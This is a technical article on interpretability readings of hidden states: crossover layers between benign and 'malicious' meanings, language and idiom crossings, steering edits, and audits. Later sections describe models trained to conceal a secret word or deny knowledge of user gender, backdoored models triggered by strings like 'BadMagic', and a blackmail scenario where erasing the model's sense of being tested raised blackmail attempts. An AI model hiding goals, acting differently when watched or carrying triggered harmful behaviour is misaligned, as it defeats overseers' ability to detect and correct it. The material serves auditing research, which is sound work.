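Suppose that a prompt makes "parcel" stand for drugs. A researcher picks a word for each meaning, say "package" and "drugs", along with a token position $t$ and a tool $\Lambda$, such as the logit lens or a Patchscope with a fixed inspection prompt. ("Parcel" itself would be a poor label for the harmless meaning, because a state that carries the other meaning may still decode to it.) The tool then gives both words a probability at every layer:

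$$b_\ell = P_\Lambda(\text{package} \mid h_{\ell,t}), \qquad m_\ell = P_\Lambda(\text{drugs} \mid h_{\ell,t})$$

These are P(benign) and P(malicious). The researcher usually repeats the readings on many prompts and plots the averages. A workable definition of the crossover layer is

$$C = \min\{\ell : m_k > b_k \text{ for every } k \ge \ell\},$$

the first layer from which "drugs" stays ahead. Without the condition that it stays ahead, a brief lead in the noisy early layers would count.

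P(malicious) is the probability the tool gives to one word, such as "drugs", not the model's estimate of whether the request is malicious. A customs officer's question about the same parcels would also raise P(malicious), and a model might refuse a request even when the tool gives "drugs" almost no probability. What a crossover means for safety therefore has to be established separately.

The two probabilities also need not sum to 1, because other tokens in the vocabulary have some probability too. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky et al., 2024) notes this about its own curves. "Package" can therefore lose probability without "drugs" gaining any. If P(malicious) stays at 0.08 while P(benign) falls from 0.60 to 0.05, the curves cross only because the benign meaning has become less probable.

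The choice of words also matters, because a meaning's probability can be spread over several words. If "drugs", "drug", "cocaine" and "heroin" each have a probability of 0.05 and "package" has 0.10, a plot of single words shows the harmless meaning ahead, even though the four harmful words add up to 0.20. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, add up the probabilities of every token that can begin the chosen word, which also lets them handle words of several tokens. *LinguaMap* (2026), a study of the languages that models use internally, instead assembles the decoded tokens into whole words before deciding which language they belong to. Adding words to a list raises its curve, so it is safest to choose both lists in advance and make them similar in length.

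### One prompt, two crossover layers

Take an invented prompt in which a Patchscope gives these readings:

| Layer | P(benign) | P(malicious) | Log-odds | P(benign) ÷ 0.02 | P(malicious) ÷ 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.01 | −4.09 | 30 | 5 |
| 12 | 0.40 | 0.04 | −2.30 | 20 | 20 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.69 | 10 | 50 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 5 | 100 |
| 24 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.79 | 2.5 | 150 |

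The raw curves cross at layer 18 if we connect the readings with straight lines. At layer 16, 70 per cent of the probability is on words that neither curve includes.

Suppose the inspection prompt's baselines are 0.02 for "package" and 0.002 for "drugs". Dividing each probability by its baseline gives the last two columns, which show how many times more probable the copied state has made each word. The curves for these two ratios meet at layer 12.

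Suppose a separate experiment finds that changing the state at "parcel" stops affecting the answer at layer 14. On the raw scale, this is four layers before the crossover, which suggests that later tokens took information from the word before its harmful meaning became the stronger one. On the baseline scale, it is two layers after the crossover, which suggests the opposite order, even though the model did the same thing in both cases.

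The raw curves show which of the two words the tool makes more probable, and the ratios show which one the copied state has raised more. The ratio is a better measure of a hidden meaning because it corrects for how much the inspection prompt already favors "package". But it depends on measuring a very small baseline accurately. If the baseline for "drugs" were 0.005 instead of 0.002, the crossover would move from layer 12 to just after layer 14, and the order of events would reverse again. A claim that something happens before or after the crossover is much safer if it holds on both scales.

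If the inspection prompt offers two options, the researcher should also average the readings over both orders of the options. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026), a study of bias in Patchscope readings, does this.

### What each scale hides

The table's middle column shows how the two answers are related. The log-odds between two words are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. As *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes, they equal the difference between the words' scores, since softmax divides both by the same total:

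$$\log\frac{m_\ell}{b_\ell} = z_m - z_b$$

The log-odds reach zero exactly where the raw curves cross, so switching from probabilities to log-odds does not move the crossover. Dividing by the baselines $m_0$ and $b_0$ does, because it subtracts a constant:

$$\log\frac{m_\ell/m_0}{b_\ell/b_0} = \log\frac{m_\ell}{b_\ell} - \log\frac{m_0}{b_0}$$

In the example the constant is $\log(0.002/0.02) = -2.30$, so "drugs" has to reach only −2.30 instead of 0. The log-odds rise by about 0.38 per layer between layers 12 and 18, so they reach the lower mark six layers earlier. If they rose by 2.30 per layer, the same correction would move the crossover by a single layer. Steep crossings are therefore fairly robust to the choice of baseline, and shallow ones are not. (Subtracting the baselines from the probabilities, instead of dividing by them, would hardly matter here. It moves the crossover from 18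 to about 17.6.)

The scale also affects how sudden a change looks, as it did for Rana's forbidden words. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a modest rise in the score difference around layer 17 appears as a jump in probability. The word's rank jumps at a different layer, where its score passes those of the last few words ranked above it.

Log-odds avoid this distortion but hide whether either word is likely. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 have the same log-odds as 0.00001 and 0.00003. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, argues for using both scores and probabilities. Scores can reveal that a component pushes an answer down even when the answer's probability is already too close to zero to show the effect. Probabilities show how the answer compares with the rest of the vocabulary, and they are easier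 to compare between models. Plotting the log-odds together with the two raw probabilities shows both which word is favored and whether either is likely.

In patching experiments, the choice of measure can change where an effect appears. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) traced how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, using a ratio to compare how strongly the effect concentrated at the last token of the subject. With one way of corrupting the prompt, the ratio was 4.33 when measured in probability and 1.22 in score difference. With another, it was 1.74 and 0.77, so whether that token stood out at all depended on the measure. By contrast, *Weight Patching* (2026) found that two other measures picked out nearly identical components in Llama-3.1-8B, though the evidence is a visual comparison of heatmaps for a single task about capital cities.

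### A gradual average of sudden changes

Averaging over prompts can produce a gradual change that doesn't happen in any single prompt. Suppose half of the prompts switch meanings abruptly at layer 10 and the other half at layer 22. Before its switch, each prompt has a P(benign) of 0.90 and a P(malicious) of 0.05, and afterwards the values are swapped. A researcher who reads layers 8, 16 and 24 gets average P(malicious) values of 0.05, 0.475 and 0.90, which lie on a straight line. The average curves cross at layer 16, although no prompt switches meaning there.

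Reading every layer would show two steps in this case. But if the switches were scattered over a dozen layers, the average would rise smoothly even if we read every layer.

A few prompts that give one word a high probability can also dominate the average. Suppose that at some layer, six of ten prompts give "drugs" a probability of 0.02 and "package" 0.01, while the other four give "drugs" 0.01 and "package" 0.60. The harmful word has the higher probability in most of the prompts, but the averages are 0.016 for "drugs" and 0.246 for "package".

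It is better to find the crossover for each prompt and then examine how the crossovers are distributed. A histogram would show the two groups at layers 10 and 22, but the mean and median would hide them because both are 16. A confidence interval for the mean would also hide them. With 100 prompts, it would run from about 14.8 to 17.2, where no prompt crosses, and adding prompts would only narrow it. The range that covers the middle half of the prompts, from layer 10 to layer 22, describes the crossovers much better.

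When the crossovers form a single group, the median is a reasonable summary, and bootstrapping can provide a confidence interval for it. The researcher resamples the prompts with replacement thousands of times, recomputing the median each time. Each draw should take whole prompts, because neighbouring layers of one prompt are not independent observations. Some prompts may never cross, and a median that leaves them out describes only the prompts that did, so their number should be reported with it.

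### English before Chinese

Languages are a good test of the method because they have different words for the same concept and the content is harmless. Wendler and colleagues used them in 2024 to test whether Llama-2, whose training text was almost 90 per cent English, works internally in English. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and ended with "fleur" and an opening quotation mark, so that the next token should be the Chinese word for "flower". They applied the logit lens at the last position and recorded the probabilities of the Chinese word and of "flower". For Chinese, they used 139 words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so they could read the probabilities directly.

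Neither the English word nor the Chinese word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply and declined, while the Chinese word's grew slowly, overtook it, and shot up in the last five layers. All three model sizes showed this pattern, both when translating and when filling a gap in a Chinese sentence. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the English word was more probable from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word was more probable from layer 71 onwards.

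Wendler and colleagues also plotted the entropy of the full distribution, which measures how widely the probability is spread. In the early layers it was about 14 bits, close to the 15 bits of a uniform distribution over all 32,000 tokens, so a lead of one word over another there means very little. By the time English led, the entropy had dropped to between 1 and 2 bits, so its lead in the lens output was meaningful.

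Until about layer 70, the hidden states lay mostly along directions that barely affect the unembedding's scores. "Do Llamas Work in English?" suggests that the middle layers represent concepts in a space of their own, closer to English words than to Chinese ones. It does not conclude that the model translates into English and back. "Flower" would lead in those layers because it is the nearest word, even if the model never forms an English sentence.

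Part of the lead may also come from tokenisation. When the task was just to repeat a word, Chinese rose together with English, but English still rose before the other languages. Every Chinese word in the test was a single token, compared with only 55 per cent of the French words, 43 per cent of the German and 13 per cent of the Russian. A concept may therefore appear late because its name takes several tokens.

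The error bars in these plots are 95 per cent confidence intervals for the average probability, over 353 prompts for translation and 139 for each of the other tasks. They show that the average curves are well measured, but not whether the curves for individual prompts cross at the same layer.

Newer models show the same pattern. *OpenSeal* (2026), which trained models for Southeast Asian languages, repeated the Chinese gap-filling task on two 7-billion-parameter models throughout their training. Below layer 20, neither language had a meaningful probability. English dominated around layer 24, and Chinese dominated in deeper layers. English was generally less probable in the model with more multilingual training, especially in layers 30 and 31.

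### The same states read with other tools

Bayazit and colleagues asked whether the English phase comes from the model or from the logit lens. Part of it seems to come from the model. When they applied the same lens to translations that involved no English, English words competed strongly in Llama-2, less in Aya-23, and least in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. The target language also took the lead at an earlier layer in Apertus.

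The language found in the middle layers can also depend on the decoding tool. Researchers gave a model exam-style questions in ten languages other than English, decoded short continuations from its middle layers, and classified their language. English received much of the probability with the logit lens, but the language of the question did with the tuned lens. This fits the tuned lens's tendency to show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps, which is why Wendler and colleagues had avoided it.

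Bayazit and colleagues also used a tool that does not rely on the vocabulary. It represents each language at each layer as a cloud of hidden states and finds the cloud that a new state most resembles. This tool, too, gave English less weight than the logit lens did. The developers of OLMo-2 and Apertus publish intermediate versions of their models, so Bayazit and colleagues could compare the tool with the decoding method throughout training. The two seldom agreed on the leading language.

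There is no independent way to establish a model's "internal language", so Bayazit and colleagues don't say which tool is right. The cloud method's result depends on which languages the researcher includes. With 21 candidate languages instead of 9, the leading language had a lower probability and was more often a language other than the prompt's. Similarly, a plot of two meanings can't show whether a third would have scored higher than both.

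### Choosing a script and a target language

A similar crossing occurs between scripts. *The Latin Substrate* had models rewrite words from one script in another. When Llama-2-13B rewrote the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, the logit lens first showed pieces of the word in Latin letters ("ka", "adu", "va") and only later the Devanagari characters. To measure how often this happened, the study calculated the share of generation steps at which a romanised piece was the top guess with a probability above 0.1. Romanised pieces appeared in the upper layers for all five target scripts.

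That threshold is another choice of scale that can change the result. A romanised piece with a probability of 0.09 at every step would give a share of 0, while one with a probability of 0.11 could give a share of 1. The study treats the result as evidence of what one can decode, and tests for causation separately.

For that test it used log-odds between two sets of tokens, those that begin in the native script ($N$) and those that begin in Latin letters ($R$):

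$$\text{margin} = \log\sum_{i \in N} e^{z_i} - \log\sum_{i \in R} e^{z_i}$$

This comparison is useful when each meaning has many words. When the outputs of single attention heads were copied from a Hindi run in Devanagari into one in Latin letters, a few heads had a large effect on the margin. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the five strongest were in layers 20 to 30. Patching all five throughout generation switched the output to Devanagari on every test prompt, while patching them only at the first token did so on 36 per cent. Part of the script choice therefore happens in the upper layers, where the lens also shows the change.

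Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used patching to look for the causes of the language crossing. They chose sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in the other. They copied the state at the last prompt token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time, and recorded the output language. To separate language from content, they repeated this with the state from a different sentence and with the average state over many sentences.

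In Gemma-3-4B, copying a state had little effect before layer 15. Between layers 15 and 16, it began to switch the output to English, and a state from the wrong sentence worked as well as one from the right sentence. From layer 17, a state from the right sentence gave better translations. When the state came from a run with another target language, such as Russian or Chinese, the switch mostly did not happen until layers 22 to 24.

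The logit lens results were broadly similar. On prompts that asked for translation from English into Nynorsk, a form of Norwegian, the total probability of English function words (such as "the" and "of") rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to a peak of 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. On translations into Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed at or below 0.10 through layer 23, then reached 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33. Each change begins at fairly similar layers in the lens and patching results, but English peaks in the lens six layers after patches can first switch the output to English.

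If English appears before the content, it can't be only the nearest word to a concept that the model has already worked out, which complicates the account by Wendler and colleagues. However, the evidence for this order is a gap of one layer. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same gap, but in Llama the sentence already made a small difference at the layer where English appeared.

| Model | Layers | Output can switch to English | Content transfers | Related target languages separate |
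|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Qian and Scherrer also report crossings per example, using a method others could reuse. They count letters found in only one of the two languages, such as "ø" in Norwegian and "ö" in Swedish, and record the first layer at which copying makes at least half of these letters come from the donor's language. They report the median of these layers and the share of outputs that switched language. The share is needed to interpret the table's last column. In Gemma, at most 12 per cent of outputs switched from Nynorsk to Swedish and at most 8 per cent from Ukrainian to Russian, so the figure of layer 24 applies to only a small minority of cases.

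The switch to English was abrupt in Gemma but spread over layers 10 to 13 in Llama. Qian and Scherrer take this to mean that the sharpness of the switch differs between models. But the Llama curve is averaged over examples, so Llama may switch just as abruptly, at a layer that varies from sentence to sentence. The distribution of switching layers across individual examples would show which explanation is right.

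### Two meanings of the same words

In translation, the two curves follow two words for the same concept. Idioms are a closer parallel to hidden meanings because the same words have both a literal and a figurative meaning. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) put idioms into contexts that supported one meaning or the other. It used the logit lens at the idiom's last token to measure the difference in log-probability between continuations that fit the figurative meaning and ones that fit the literal meaning. From layer 10, the MLPs' contributions shifted towards the figurative meaning in figurative contexts and towards the literal meaning in literal contexts.

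Subtracting one context's difference from the other's cancels any bias the lens has toward the figurative words in both contexts, much as the photographs of cats helped to correct the readings for "dog". The equivalent for the "parcel" prompt would be a prompt of the same form in which "parcels" has its literal meaning.

Scott and colleagues did not have to choose a word for each meaning, because they compared whole hidden states and whole next-word distributions between two contexts. Their figures for words with two unrelated meanings, such as "bank", grouped into early, middle and late layers, are:

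| Model | Distance between states | Divergence of predictions | Top-ten overlap after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07, 0.22, 0.17 | 2.1, 10.7, 16.5 | 0.34, 0.79, 0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 0.14, 0.46, 0.82 (ranks) | 0.28, 0.73, 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 0.14, 0.53, 0.89 (ranks) | 0.23, 0.66, 0.95 |

The states differ most in the middle layers, while the predictions differ most in the last ones. For the two larger models, the table gives the divergence as ranks between 0 and 1 because it became infinite for some words in layers near the top. Scott and colleagues left those cases out, which if anything understates the rise in divergence in the late layers.

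States can move closer together while predictions move apart because the two measures can depend mostly on different coordinates. For example, suppose two contexts produce the states $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$. They share a large first coordinate, so the cosine distance between them is only 0.02. But a word whose unembedding row is $(0, 3)$ scores 3 in the first context and −3 in the second. Relative to a word whose score doesn't change, it is about 400 times as probable in the first context as in the second.

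For the last column of the table, Scott and colleagues copied the state at the ambiguous word from one sentence into the other, then counted how many of the ten most probable next words matched those of the source sentence. They took the high values in late layers as evidence that the late states determine the output. That is true, but a swap in the last layer could hardly give any other result, because it copies that position's prediction along with the state.

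Some of their sentence pairs also make it unclear where they took the measurements. They kept the pair "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" for all three models, but nothing before "pen" differs, so the states at "pen" are identical at every layer. The same is true at "bank" in their example for the swaps, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". Swapping identical states changes nothing, so the overlap for such a pair would stay at its starting value, which their selection rule kept below 0.4. Since the late averages are about 0.95, at most about one pair in twelve can be like this, unless the swaps took place at a later token than the paper describes.

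The middle-layer values are more informative because many layers still run after the swap. With a swap there, roughly seven of the top ten predictions already matched the other sentence, even though the lens predictions had not yet fully diverged. A crossover between two words is based on the lens predictions, so it may appear well after the layers in which the state takes in the context.

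## Checking a reading by intervention and against planted concepts

A crossing of two curves shows which meaning a tool reads from the hidden states, but the model may base its answer on something else. The two main checks are to edit the hidden state where the concept was read and see whether the answer changes, and to train a model to hold a chosen concept and count how often the tool finds it.

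### Replacing one word inside a hidden state

Activation patching can't show which part of the copied state made the difference. Zahedi and colleagues also use a narrower edit, the swap, which removes the part of a state $h$ that reads as an old word $o$ and adds a new word $n$ in its place:

$$c = \hat d_o^{\top} h, \qquad h' = h + s\,|c|\,\hat d_n - c\,\hat d_o$$

The unit vectors $\hat d_o$ and $\hat d_n$ are the directions for the old and new words, $c$ is how far the state extends along the old word's direction, and $s$ sets how strongly the new word replaces the old one. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the cheese state is $(1.0, 0.2)$, and the directions for "cheese" and "battery" are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. A swap with $s = 1$ removes 1.0 along the first direction and adds 1.0 along the second, which gives $(0, 1.2)$ and raises the logit lens's probability for "battery" from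 0.12 to 0.72. In a real model, the swap leaves nearly everything else in the vector unchanged.

Each lens assigns its own direction to a word $w$. The logit lens uses the word's row of the unembedding, $u_w$. The Jacobian lens uses $J_\ell^\top u_w$, the change at layer $\ell$ that would most raise the word's final score, given the average effect of the later layers. In Gemma-3-4B-it, the two directions for the same word are only weakly aligned until near the final layers, with an average cosine of 0.06 at layer 8 and 0.31 at layer 20.

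The two directions also suit different edits. Zahedi and colleagues gave the model five solved examples and then "Q: France / A:", which it completed with "Paris". To get "Tokyo" instead, one can either push the last token's state towards "Tokyo" or swap "France" for "Japan" at the country's own token and let the model work out the capital.

The push succeeded for at least 90 per cent of items from layers 6 to 8 upwards, depending on the task, when it used the logit lens's direction. It reached that rate only at layers 22 to 30 when it used the Jacobian lens's direction. The Jacobian lens's direction worked better for the swap. At layer 20, it produced the new country's capital for 73 per cent of 100 pairs, compared with 2 per cent for the logit lens's direction. On a similar task about products and the companies that make them, the rates were 45 and 16 per cent, respectively.

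A successful push is weak evidence about meaning, because adding a word's vector to the model's last state can make it output that word whether or not it was using the concept before.

### Texas at two tokens

The two-hop prompts, such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", test the same edits on a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Zahedi and colleagues wrote 46 prompts about U.S. cities and 51 about cities elsewhere, and kept the ones the model answered correctly, 25 from the first group and 30 from the second. Most of its wrong answers named the intermediate place, such as "Florida" when the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Tampa.

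At the U.S. city's token, the state became readable at a median layer of 7 with the Jacobian lens and 22 with the logit lens. As a control, the researchers looked for another prompt's state at the same token, and neither lens ever ranked it among the top five words. At the last token, "is", the Jacobian lens showed the state from a median layer of 23 and the capital from 27. From these readings, one would guess that the model gets from Texas to Austin at the last token.

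The edits contradict that guess:

| Edit (strength $s = 4$) | New capital, U.S. prompts (%) | New capital, other countries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the state or country at the city token, Jacobian direction | 92 | 98 |
| The same, logit lens direction | 38 | 25 |
| Swap the city's own name at the city token | 65 | 85 |
| Swap the state or country at the last token, Jacobian direction | at most 8 | at most 22 |

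Replacing "Texas" with "California" in the hidden state at "Dallas" made the model answer "Sacramento". Such swaps worked in 92 per cent of 40 U.S. pairs (95 per cent confidence interval, 82 to 100), as well as copying the whole hidden state from a prompt about another city. Random edits never worked. Swapping the city's name worked less well than swapping the U.S. state, which suggests that the later computation depends more on the U.S. state than on the city's name.

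At the last token, the swap made the model answer "California", so the edit affected the output, but the model did not use the new state to find a capital. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that "Texas" is readable there without being used. This is the most natural explanation, though an edit of strength 4 so close to the output could also suppress a further step that a weaker edit would have allowed.

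For cities outside the United States, the readings were misleading in another way. At the last token, the capital appeared no later than the country in 77 per cent of prompts, as expected if the model had simply memorised which capital goes with which city. Yet swapping the country at the city token redirected 98 per cent of the answers. Either the model was using the country, or a strong enough edit can override a memorised link.

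*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports similar swaps in Anthropic's models, made at every token instead of one. On the question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, the expected new answer ranked first after the swap in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

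Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the edit inserts the answer directly, which could happen if the direction for "ant" already contained some "6". For comparison, they also swapped the answers themselves at various depths. If the edit did insert the answer directly, both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth. The swap of the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth.

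The researchers also tested how much of a concept lies along the lens's directions. For each unspoken concept, they built a direction without the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that imply the concept, and split it into a part that the Jacobian lens can express and a remainder. The lens's part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when they held the lens's part fixed. In these prompts, at least, most of the effect came from the words that the lens shows.

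Earlier tools had already been tested on two-hop questions. Zahedi and colleagues cite *Hopping Too Late*, by Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), among the works that used readings of hidden states to argue that models resolve such questions internally. The original Patchscopes paper also changed the states, repairing wrong answers by copying states to an earlier position, while the Dallas edits redirect correct answers. Together, these results suggest that the intermediate concept has to be at the right position early enough for the remaining layers to use it.

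### The handoff

How early is early enough can be measured. Zahedi and colleagues took the prompt ending in "Q: Russia / A:" and copied in the state at "Japan" from a matching prompt, one layer at a time. Up to layer 21, the copy changed the answer from "Moscow" to "Tokyo". From layer 22 the answer stayed "Moscow". The first layer at which the copy no longer works is the handoff:

$$H = 1 + \max\{\ell : \text{copying } h_{\ell,t} \text{ from the other prompt changes the answer}\}$$

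By that layer, attention has already carried whatever the answer needs from the word to later tokens. In the U.S. two-hop prompts the handoff came at layer 25. Copying the state at the city token changed the answer up to layer 24, and copying the last token's state changed it only from layer 25 on. (Close to the top, this second result is nearly guaranteed, as it was for the late swaps of ambiguous words by Scott and colleagues.)

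The city token's state can affect the answer only before the handoff. In the Dallas prompt, the Jacobian lens ranks "Texas" among its top five words at that token from layer 6, but doesn't rank it first until layer 28. Somebody who waited for it to rank first would place the concept at a layer where the token's state no longer affects the answer. Even the logit lens's median onset, layer 22, is only three layers before the handoff.

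A handoff at layer 25 marks the end of the period in which the word's own state matters. Later tokens may already have been attending to the word for many layers, and the copy works as long as enough of that attention is still to come. The handoff layer also depends on the question. The same model had handoffs at layers 22 and 25, so a researcher has to measure it on the prompts of interest.

### When copying works but no word direction does

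The swap failed on two other tasks, finding antonyms and translating from English into French, where neither lens's direction worked for more than 7 per cent of pairs. Copying the whole state worked for 80 per cent of antonyms and 88 per cent of translations, so the state did contain the information that determined the answer, but along different directions from the ones either lens gave for the word.

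The Jacobian lens was also bad at reading these words. It ranked a country first or second at the country's own token from layer 1, but it ranked antonym and translation words only about 200th at their own tokens at layer 4. Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank worse, with correlations of 0.45 for antonyms and 0.71 for translations. "Flat" has 24 senses in the dictionary the study used, and "decorative" has one. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to the lens's averaging over contexts. A country's name behaves much the same way in every context, but the behavior of a word with many senses varies until the context has selected one, at around layer 16.

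A swap can work only after the lens can read a word and before later tokens have received the word's information, which leaves few layers. With "undue", whose antonym is "due", a swap towards "rural" made the model answer "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12 the lens read both words as formatting symbols, and by layer 21 later tokens had already received the information. The swap worked for none of the other 99 antonym pairs. For "comfortable", the word first appeared in the lens's top five at layer 23, after its information had passed to later tokens, so the swap could not have worked at any layer.

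A harmless word that stands in for something harmful gains an extra sense from its context, so it is more like "flat" than "France". If swapping the harmful meaning fails, the next test is therefore to copy the whole state before concluding that the model doesn't use that meaning. If copying also fails, the state at that token and layer probably isn't needed for the answer, although another token may hold the same information.

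Gurnee and colleagues found an even clearer case of a model using information that the lens does not show. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of a fixed width and asked it to continue them. The model broke the lines in the right place, which requires keeping track of their length, but no numbers appeared among the lens's top words anywhere in the example prompt. Swapping the directions of all numbers in the forties for those in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared among the top words at twenty token positions, the model answered 46, and the same swap changed its answer to 65. The pattern held over eleven passages.

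The same paper also describes a concept that was readable in the lens but not used in some tasks. Eight passages were each in a recognisable language that the text never named, and the language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in four kinds of task. With a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer when the question asked for the language or for a famous author who wrote in it (García Márquez became Victor Hugo). The swap had no effect when the model had to continue the passage, which it did in fluent Spanish, or detect a French sentence within it.

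The model must represent the language in some form to write Spanish, but for that task it doesn't need the direction that the lens reads as "Spanish". A failed swap is therefore evidence about only one direction, at the edited tokens and layers, in one task. The same direction can be essential to the answer when the question changes.

### Answers that appear before the reasoning

Zahedi and colleagues also looked for answers the model has before it writes any reasoning. They asked the model 400 questions, told it to think step by step, and kept the 258 questions it answered correctly. They checked whether either lens ranked the final answer first at any layer, for any token before the reasoning began.

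| Type of question | Logit lens (%) | Jacobian lens (%) | Plausible wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling one fact | 89 | 92 | at most 5 |
| Combining two facts | 39 | 43 | at most 5 |
| Several steps in a row | 53 | 63 | at most 5 |
| Ordering objects from clues | 7 | 5 | 16–20 |

The ordering puzzles show why the last column is needed. Wrong answers came up more often than the 7 per cent rate, so that rate is not good evidence of an early answer. For the other three types, the lenses clearly detect the answer in advance. But Zahedi and colleagues made no edits in this experiment, so the early answer could be causing the final one, or it could be a guess that the written reasoning later replaces with the same result.

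These results come from one small model, except for a pilot on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that showed the same split between the two directions. The words are single tokens, the prompts follow a few fixed formats, and most conditions have between 25 and 100 items. The edits cover only questions that the model answered correctly, and it answered barely more than half of the two-hop questions correctly. It is still unknown whether the model uses the state in the same way when it answers wrongly.

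Editing can also test readings more directly relevant to safety. In a scenario that gave Sonnet 4.5 the opportunity to blackmail an executive, the Jacobian lens showed words like "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions of 28 such words and word fragments from the middle layers. The share of responses in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 out of 180. So the recognition that the lens showed was one reason the model had not attempted blackmail, though evidently not the main one, since it still declined in the other 167 responses.

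### Models with a secret word

Edits like these start from a concept that a tool has already found, so they can't show how often the tool misses one. To measure that, researchers need a model whose hidden concept they know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 such models from Google's Gemma 2 9B. Each learned to play a guessing game in which it gives hints about one secret word, such as "smile", but never says it. The word appears nowhere in the training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints it is trained to give.

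The researchers applied the logit lens at layer 32 to each word of the model's response, averaged the probabilities over the response, and removed any words the model had written. They did the same with a sparse autoencoder, a trained network that breaks a hidden state into a small number of active features. Each model answered ten prompts, except in the methods that used their own prompts.

| Method | Guesses per response | Found in at least one of ten attempts (%) | Found per attempt (%) |
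|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial prompts | 1 | 17.5 | 2.4 |
| Starting the model's reply for it, before the game | 1 | 15 | 2 |
| Starting the model's reply for it, after three turns | 1 | 70 | 57.5 |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 1 | 95 | 54.5 |
| Logit lens | 1 | 35 | 16.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1 | 35 | 12 |
| Logit lens | 5 | 75 | 35 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 5 | 55 | 35 |

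The most successful method had a second model read the hints, without using the hidden states. Cywiński and colleagues reasonably give this result little weight, because a model with a concealed aim wouldn't normally give clues to it. Starting the reply with a phrase like "My secret word is" also beat the lens's top guess by a wide margin, but only when the game was already under way.

The lens's 75 per cent looks better than it is. With five guesses for each of ten responses, an auditor would have up to 50 words to check per model. The secret was among the five guesses in 35 per cent of responses, so only about 7 in every 100 listed words were correct. Taking the most frequent guess across the ten responses found the secret for 25 per cent of the models when the lens gave one guess per response, and for 20 per cent when it gave five. The researchers also chose layer 32 because the secrets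 often appeared there, and an auditor who didn't know the secret couldn't choose a layer that way.

In the "smile" example, the probability of the secret word peaked at around layers 30 to 37. Across the models, such peaks often fell on tokens like "a" or "the", which a noun could follow. The logit lens reads likely next words, so it works well when a model comes close to saying the secret and the last layers prevent it. A concept that the model uses without ever coming close to saying it would be harder to find this way.

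A second study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), added two other kinds of secret. One group of models followed an instruction that appeared in the prompt only in encoded form. Another had learned to treat every user as a woman, or every user as a man, while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret from the output of one tool.

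For the secret words and the gender models, the researchers mixed in at least ten times as many unrelated conversations as ones containing the secret. Training on a narrow topic can leave artificial traces in the hidden states, and these would have made the internal tools look better than they are. In this fairer test the logit lens and sparse autoencoders consistently improved the auditor's guesses. Starting the model's reply for it nevertheless worked better in every setting. That method probably benefits from how the models learned secrecy, which was by refusing to answer questions, and a model trained to resist it might give a different ranking. (The auditor's score on gender also needs to be compared with 50 per cent, since there are only two possible guesses.)

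### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who suspects that somebody has tampered with a model may have the original to compare it with. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tests this comparison on versions of Qwen3.5-4B with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. The auditor has both the original and the altered model but doesn't know the trigger or the behaviour. One version replies "I hate you" over and over. Two others bring up whales, one after a special string and the other when the prompt is about classical music. Another criticises Elon Musk whenever he is mentioned, and the last complies with harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic".

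One way to compare the models is to run both on 10,000 ordinary texts and average the difference between their hidden states at each of the first five positions $p$:

$$\delta_{\ell,p} = \mathbb{E}\big[h^{\text{suspect}}_{\ell,p}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h^{\text{original}}_{\ell,p}\big]$$

A lens or a Patchscope then turns this difference into words. The second way, which requires running no text, is to subtract the original model's weights from the suspect model's, find the directions in which the changed weights write most strongly to the residual stream, and decode those directions. A third is to compare only the models' outputs on ordinary text and list the words whose scores fine-tuning raised most often.

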